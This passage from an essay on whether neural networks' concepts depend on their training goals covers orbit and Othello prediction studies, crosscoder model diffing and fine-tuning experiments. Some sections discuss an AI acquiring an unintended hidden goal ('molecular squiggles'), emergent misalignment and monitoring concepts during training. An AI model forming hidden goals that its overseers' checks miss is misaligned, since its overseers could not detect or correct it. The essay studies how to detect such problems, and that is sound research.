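A more informative experiment would keep all the rules but make the checkmated player the winner. Threats of checkmate would matter as much as before, but a player would have no obvious reason to value a queen at nine pawns. If the network still developed most of the usual concepts, a shared goal would be a poor explanation for them.

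### Planets without gravity

Winning at chess is a single goal, but a program has to judge a huge variety of positions to achieve it. Predicting the next item in a sequence can require much less. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict planets' next positions, using simulations of ten million solar systems. Its predictions for new solar systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

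In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler could predict orbits very well by describing them as ellipses. Newton later explained the ellipses by a force proportional to each of the two masses and to 1/r², where r is the distance between them. To find out whether the network had made the same step, Vafa and colleagues trained it a little further on a small number of correct forces and examined how it extended them to other cases, which tests what it treats as similar. A network that works with Newton's quantities should need only a few examples to get the rest right.

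After the network had learned from 1% of the forces in our solar system, it predicted the others poorly. The researchers then trained it on forces from thousands of other solar systems and used a program to find a formula that matched its predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas. None was Newton's, and some didn't depend on distance at all. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

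This is much what the telos argument would predict, because a network can continue an ellipse without any concept of force. In these simulations the planets are far lighter than their suns and don't pull on each other, so a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path. A network that only predicts positions doesn't need to represent that mass. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Vafa and colleagues also simulated pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion, and the resulting formula was still wrong.

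They found clearer evidence of what networks keep in the board game Othello. They trained several kinds of network on records of games to predict the next move, and each network's top-rated move was legal about 90% of the time. They then trained networks to reconstruct the board from the moves played. The reconstruction was often wrong, but the wrong board frequently had exactly the same legal moves as the real one. In further tests, all the networks tended to treat different boards more alike if the same moves were legal on both.

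These networks had merged board states that required the same next prediction. Bisimulation would keep many of those boards separate, because boards that allow the same moves now may allow different ones a turn later. The merging also had a disadvantage, since networks whose behaviour reflected the real board more closely did better on new tasks, such as working out which player had more pieces.

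### Kepler or Newton

Vafa and colleagues compared the orbit network with Newton's theory, so its failure shows that it lacked Newton's concepts but not which concepts it had. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *From Kepler to Newton* and concluded that the failure was partly due to the format of the data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given every interval its own code. These codes were unrelated at the start of training, so the network had to learn which intervals were next to each other. Liu and colleagues found that it had learned this only roughly, and it could hardly discover a law about distance without reliably knowing which intervals were close together.

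Liu and colleagues gave their own networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers. During training, they added random noise to the past positions so that the networks learned to keep small errors from building up. They also varied how many past positions a network could use for each prediction. As with AlphaZero, they measured how well a weighted sum of a network's internal values could predict a quantity, with 1 as a perfect score.

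| Past positions the network can use | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network represented Newton's force almost perfectly when it was given two of the planet's positions, and Kepler's ellipse when it was given a hundred. The difference came from the information available to the network, since the training objective was the same in both cases. With a hundred positions, the network can fit an ellipse and continue the curve. Its predictions were also more accurate, because small errors in individual positions matter less. With only two positions, it has to compute how the planet's motion is changing at that moment.

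This is awkward for anyone who expects the world alone to determine the concepts, since both networks predicted the same kind of orbit. But a realist has a good reply, because the ellipse is close to being a natural latent. You can work it out from any reasonably long stretch of an orbit, and once you know the ellipse and the planet's timing, one stretch tells you nothing more about another. The force changes as the planet moves, so different stretches don't give a single value for it. Wentworth and Lorell's theory therefore favours the ellipse, which is what the network represented when it was given enough of the orbit.

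The two descriptions are also more closely related than they appear in the table. All the suns in Liu and colleagues' simulations had the same mass, so two exact positions a known time apart determine the ellipse, and the ellipse and the planet's position determine the force per unit of mass. A system that has one description could therefore calculate the other, as with the two ways of describing a shower.

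But being able to calculate the force in principle doesn't mean that a network can use it for a new task. Liu and colleagues showed that they could read the force from a network's internal values, whereas Vafa and colleagues had asked whether a network would extend a few correct forces to new orbits. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network with Newton's concepts would cope better with situations unlike any in its training.

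## What goal-dependence would mean for reading a network's concepts

Liu and colleagues could look for Newton's force inside a network because they already had a formula for it. In much *interpretability* research, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, researchers also start with a human concept and test for it, as McGrath and colleagues did with AlphaZero. This assumes that the network has the concept, or something close to it. If it doesn't, the test may fail or mislead.

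People who worry about dangerous AI systems depend on this assumption more than most. To find out whether a system is trying to deceive someone, they need to recognise what it represents as a false belief. As Soto understood it, Wentworth's main plan is more ambitious, because it uses natural abstractions to find the goal an AI system is pursuing and replace it with a better one. People would have to recognise the old goal and find a concept in the network that expresses the new one.

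### Molecular squiggles

In their conversation about the gas, Soto asked Wentworth why he wasn't worried that natural abstractions might depend on goals. Differences in senses bothered Soto less, because developers can train a system on the large-scale tasks that people care about. But training might also give the system an unintended goal. Soto's example was a goal about "molecular squiggles", fine arrangements of molecules that mean nothing to people. By the time anyone looked inside, the system might have reshaped some of its concepts to track squiggles, and people might not understand those concepts.

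He suggested checking the system's concepts throughout training, so that people notice when the concepts begin to change. How many checks this takes depends on how strongly concepts depend on goals. If concepts change slowly, each check can start from the list of concepts people understood at the previous one. But the robot on six squares had to switch from grouping squares by column to grouping them by row as soon as someone moved the charger. If large networks were like that, people might need a trillion checks, which would make the plan unworkable. Soto thought this unlikely, but he was relying on intuition.

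Weak dependence might prevent the problem. A system trained on human-scale tasks will have human-scale concepts, and it would struggle to form a goal about squiggles without a concept of them. If the goal did form, the system might pursue it so badly that further training removed it. This last step fails if the system performs its assigned tasks well anyway, perhaps because doing so helps it get more squiggles. Soto guessed that Wentworth held an intermediate view, that concepts depend on goals too much for AI to be safe by default but too little to require a trillion checks.

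### Not held and not learnable

Wentworth replied that he could probably understand squiggles once he paid attention to them, since generally intelligent agents can learn new concepts when they need them. He also expected that any AI capable enough to be dangerous would already track the most widely relevant features of its surroundings, including what people are generally like.

This reply is about what minds can learn, but Soto's worry is partly about which concepts they have at a given moment. The grandmasters were apparently able to learn AlphaZero's unfamiliar concepts, but they had help from researchers who had already found them. Someone who searches a network for a list of human concepts has no such help, and may find everything on the list without ever looking at the squiggles.

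Likewise, a network that could learn what people mean by "consent" from a few examples may not use that concept when it chooses an action, in which case there is nothing to monitor. Wentworth's reply is therefore more reassuring for someone who has found an unfamiliar concept and wants to understand it than for someone who still has to notice it.

The reply also applies only to natural abstractions. A system with an odd enough goal might group things that have nothing else in common, like the scrambled set of wavelengths that someone proposed to call "red". People could learn such a concept only as a long list of its members.

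### Comparing a model before and after

Researchers can partly measure how strongly concepts depend on goals. They can *fine-tune* a trained network, which means training it further, often for a new objective, and then use *model diffing* to compare the network before and after. This is the nearest thing to a direct test of Soto's worry.

The usual tool is a *crosscoder*, which is closely related to the sparse autoencoder. It learns a single list of features for both versions of the network but gives each feature two directions, one per version. It then rebuilds each version's representation of an input as

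representation ≈ Σ (activity of the feature × its direction in that version).

A feature that is useful in only one version needs a direction only in that version. If a feature's direction has length a in the fine-tuned version and b in the original, then a/(a + b) is 0.5 if both versions share the feature equally, 1 if it appears only after fine-tuning, and 0 if it has disappeared.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the features a crosscoder listed as unique to a fine-tuned model were artefacts of the training method. Such features had seemed to support the telos argument. The study compared Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, with the version fine-tuned for chat. The standard method attributed 3,176 features to the chat version alone, but most of them failed a test of whether they were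 really absent from the original. That method penalises long directions, so a feature that is faint in the original model can end up with no direction there. A feature with a length of 2 in the chat version and 0.5 in the original should score 0.8, but it scores 1 if the shorter direction is lost. A crosscoder may also list one shared concept twice, once for each version.

A different training rule, which keeps a fixed number of the most active features instead of penalising length, largely removed these errors. The chat version still had some features of its own, such as those responding to false statements by the user or to questions about the model's feelings. About 40% of these features were active mainly on the markers that separate one speaker's turn from the next. The telos argument can explain these distinctions, because a chat assistant has more use for them than a program that continues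 web pages, but people can easily understand them. Minder and colleagues can't tell whether chat training created these features or only changed when existing ones become active.

They then tested how much of the chat version's behaviour the crosscoder's features explain. When they put the original model's representations into the chat version halfway through its calculation, its predictions changed. Correcting those representations with everything in the crosscoder's list of features removed 59% of the change, averaged over whole responses. Correcting them with only what the list had failed to capture worked slightly better. The list therefore leaves out much of what chat training does, and it could leave out an unfamiliar concept too.

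### The same problems with different training

*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of training by fine-tuning copies of the same model on the same mathematical data. One copy learned to imitate complete worked solutions, and the other learned through reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers.

Both copies shared most of their features with the original. Imitation added many features that scored above 0.8 and removed a fair number of old ones, while reinforcement learning did little of either. These crosscoders used the kind of penalty that can create spurious new features, so the true numbers may be lower. The same pattern appeared in models from two families, Qwen and Llama. If goals reshape concepts, this is a little surprising, because reinforcement learning is the more goal-directed kind of training. The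 difference is probably because a model rewarded for the right answer can use the concepts it already has, whereas imitation requires it to reproduce somebody else's steps.

Shi and colleagues also identified a small set of features, 50 in one model and 16 in another, that helped the reinforcement-learning copy answer general questions the original had got wrong. When they amplified these features in the original models, between 12.5% and 56% of their wrong answers became right, depending on the model and the test. The original models seem to have had the relevant features but not used them enough.

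The researchers compared each copy with the original at five points in training and listed its 50 most distinctive features each time. Under imitation, the lists stayed much the same from early on, but under reinforcement learning, successive lists had almost nothing in common until near the end. Someone who made only a few widely spaced checks could therefore miss features that came and went. However, some of the turnover may come from the method, because separately trained crosscoders can divide up the same representations differently.

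Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* by fitting one list of features to all stages of training at once. They followed a small Qwen model through 13 checkpoints of reinforcement learning on mathematics. Only about ten features changed substantially, and the largest change near the end of the network was more than four times the largest in an early layer. The features that grew stronger mostly marked arithmetic operators, mathematical notation and the start of a new step. Those that weakened included features for the objects and units in a problem.

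Adding the strengthened features to the original model raised the proportion of answers that were both correct and in the required format from 5% to 19%. Reinforcement learning itself had raised it to 17.5%. Accuracy regardless of format changed much less, so short training had mainly taught the model to put answers it could already find into the required format. Reasoning improved more with longer training, as accuracy regardless of format rose from 30% to 41% over 2,000 further steps. About 86% of the strengthening happened in the first 50 steps, so timing also matters for anyone who plans to check concepts during training.

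### Changes that don't come from the goal

Changing the training objective can alter a network's features even when the purpose stays the same. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three small models on versions of the same data, using six methods for learning which answers people prefer. Most of the original features survived under every method, but some methods rotated features to new directions, others weakened them, and the same method could have different effects in different models.

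All six methods have the same purpose, so differences in purpose can't explain these results. Some changes were damage. Llama 3.2's average score on a conversation test fell from 6.33 to 2.12 after it was trained with a method called ORPO. So a change in features after fine-tuning doesn't by itself show that the model's concepts have adapted to a new goal.

The amount of change researchers find also depends on how they measure it. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks and compared each fine-tuned model with the original model, both directly and through a sparse autoencoder fitted to the original. The table shows the similarity in a late layer, where 1 means no change in direction.

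| Task | Raw representations | Sparse features |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools (only 50 training examples) | 0.976 | 0.873 |

Both columns can be right, because a feature counts as inactive until it passes a threshold. Suppose two features each have a threshold of 1, and fine-tuning changes their raw values from 1.05 and 0.95 to 0.95 and 1.05. The similarity of the raw values is 0.995, but a different feature is now active, so the similarity of the sparse features is 0. A similarity of 0.96 also leaves room for a noticeable difference. If two vectors have equal length, it corresponds to an angle of 16 degrees and a difference 28% as large as either vector.

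The right-hand column may overstate the change in the model's concepts, since features fitted to the original model tend to describe a fine-tuned one less well. Chopra also found that each task disturbed some features unrelated to it. These changes look more like side effects than concepts reshaped to serve a goal.

### Watching for an odd goal

None of these tasks is much like making molecular squiggles. The closest examples are ten models that *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) studied because fine-tuning had made them behave oddly. Some repeated invented facts, and others showed *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly more generally. Existing crosscoders handle such small, local changes poorly. The paper's version, which prioritises differences between the original and fine-tuned models, found directions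 that caused the odd behaviour and could be used to reduce it.

So an unusual training objective doesn't necessarily make a model unreadable. But the people who looked for these behaviours already knew what to look for, and a model can repeat an invented fact without learning any new concepts.

There is already a working example of checks throughout training in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026). At every checkpoint, the researchers give the model the same 115 neutral prompts and average its internal values. A sparse autoencoder fitted to the original model converts this average into 256 features, and a statistical model uses the changes in them to predict how misaligned the model has become. (The researchers use this as a comparison for their own method, which tracks seven traits instead.)

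Keeping the same features makes the checkpoints comparable, but such a list can describe a new concept only in terms of old ones. A concept of squiggles might appear as an odd mixture of existing features, or not at all if none of the prompts involved it. Du and colleagues' list could include it because they also fitted the list to later checkpoints. But they could do that only after those checkpoints existed, so anyone using the method during training would have to keep refitting the list.

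Most features survive a new objective in these measurements, so a trillion checks look unnecessary for fine-tuning of this kind. But the measurements test whether a model abandons concepts it already has, not whether it would have formed them if it had been trained for a different goal from the start. These models all learned from human writing first, and fine-tuning typically uses far less computation than the original training.

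### Moral concepts

One participant in the 2023 discussion of telos expected moral concepts not to converge, and thought this ruled out even weak convergence for values. They were still fairly optimistic about AI, because shared non-moral concepts would make it much easier to change a model's goals.

The conclusion doesn't follow from their premise that there are infinitely many valid moralities. There are infinitely many possible price lists, but everyone who writes one uses the concept of a price. Likewise, people who disagree about when killing is permissible can share the concepts of killing and permission. The reply in the same discussion made this point by distinguishing the menu of possible norms from the choice of what to order.

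The reply works better for some moral concepts than for others. Pain is a good candidate for convergence because it affects an animal's movements, its hormones and what it later avoids, so observers with different values could detect it from different evidence. Any group whose members need to coordinate might also have a use for "permitted" and "forbidden". Cruelty is a harder case because starving a dog and humiliating a pupil have little in common physically, and someone who didn't mind either might have no reason to group them. Cruelty is what philosophers call a *thick* concept, one that both describes and evaluates. They disagree about whether a person could apply a thick concept to new cases without at least imagining the values behind it.

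People can understand values they don't hold. An anthropologist can learn which foods a community forbids, and predict how its members will react to a new dish, without giving up any of those foods. A system that has to predict people has a similar reason to represent what they care about, so Wentworth's reply to Soto extends to human values even if they are only one set of values among infinitely many. That would help researchers find moral concepts in a network but not establish its goals, because a system that aimed to be cruel would need the concept of cruelty as much as one that aimed to be kind.

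Some evidence also suggests that fine-tuning affects concepts of this sort. In the chat model Minder and colleagues studied, one feature responded strongly to a remark about disliking French people but not at all to a question about how to build a bomb. A separate feature responded to requests for harmful instructions. Training the model to refuse seems to have created or sharpened distinctions among things people would loosely call harmful.

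Sinha and colleagues measured how well a weighted sum of a model's internal values could separate the answers people prefer from the ones they reject. Some training methods made this easier than in the original model, while others made it harder. DPO, a popular method, made it harder in two of the three models, yet both scored slightly higher on the conversation test after DPO. A model's behaviour can therefore stay as good as it was while its representation of what people prefer becomes harder to read.

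### What to rely on

Critics who see physics as a patchwork of theories expect AI systems to go on sharing many human concepts for now, because the systems learn from what people have written and photographed. But these critics want researchers to be clear about whether they are relying on that human data or on the structure of the world. If the world's structure explains the shared concepts, they should survive a change in how developers train the systems, but if the data explains them, they may not survive a change in the data, for instance when systems start to design their own experiments and learn from the results.

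This advice is sound even if weak convergence holds, because anyone who relies on a concept outside the shared core is relying on the training data or on similar goals.

The critics also warn that the features researchers have catalogued in today's models may not exist in systems trained under very different conditions. Weak convergence would make this less worrying, because features in the core should reappear. But nobody knows exactly which features those are, so researchers would still have to test for each feature they rely on in a new kind of system. Given Sinha and colleagues' results, they should probably repeat the test after fine-tuning.

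The critics attribute the convergence seen so far to human data, the scale at which people observe things and the shared biases of learning algorithms. If weak convergence holds because the world's structure makes some summaries good ones, that explanation is incomplete. The critics' own proposal could help settle the question. They want researchers to train specialised networks on scientific data from other scales and find ways to verify that what the networks learn corresponds to real structure. If a network trained only on simulated galaxies learned a familiar concept, the concept could not have come from people's photographs and captions.
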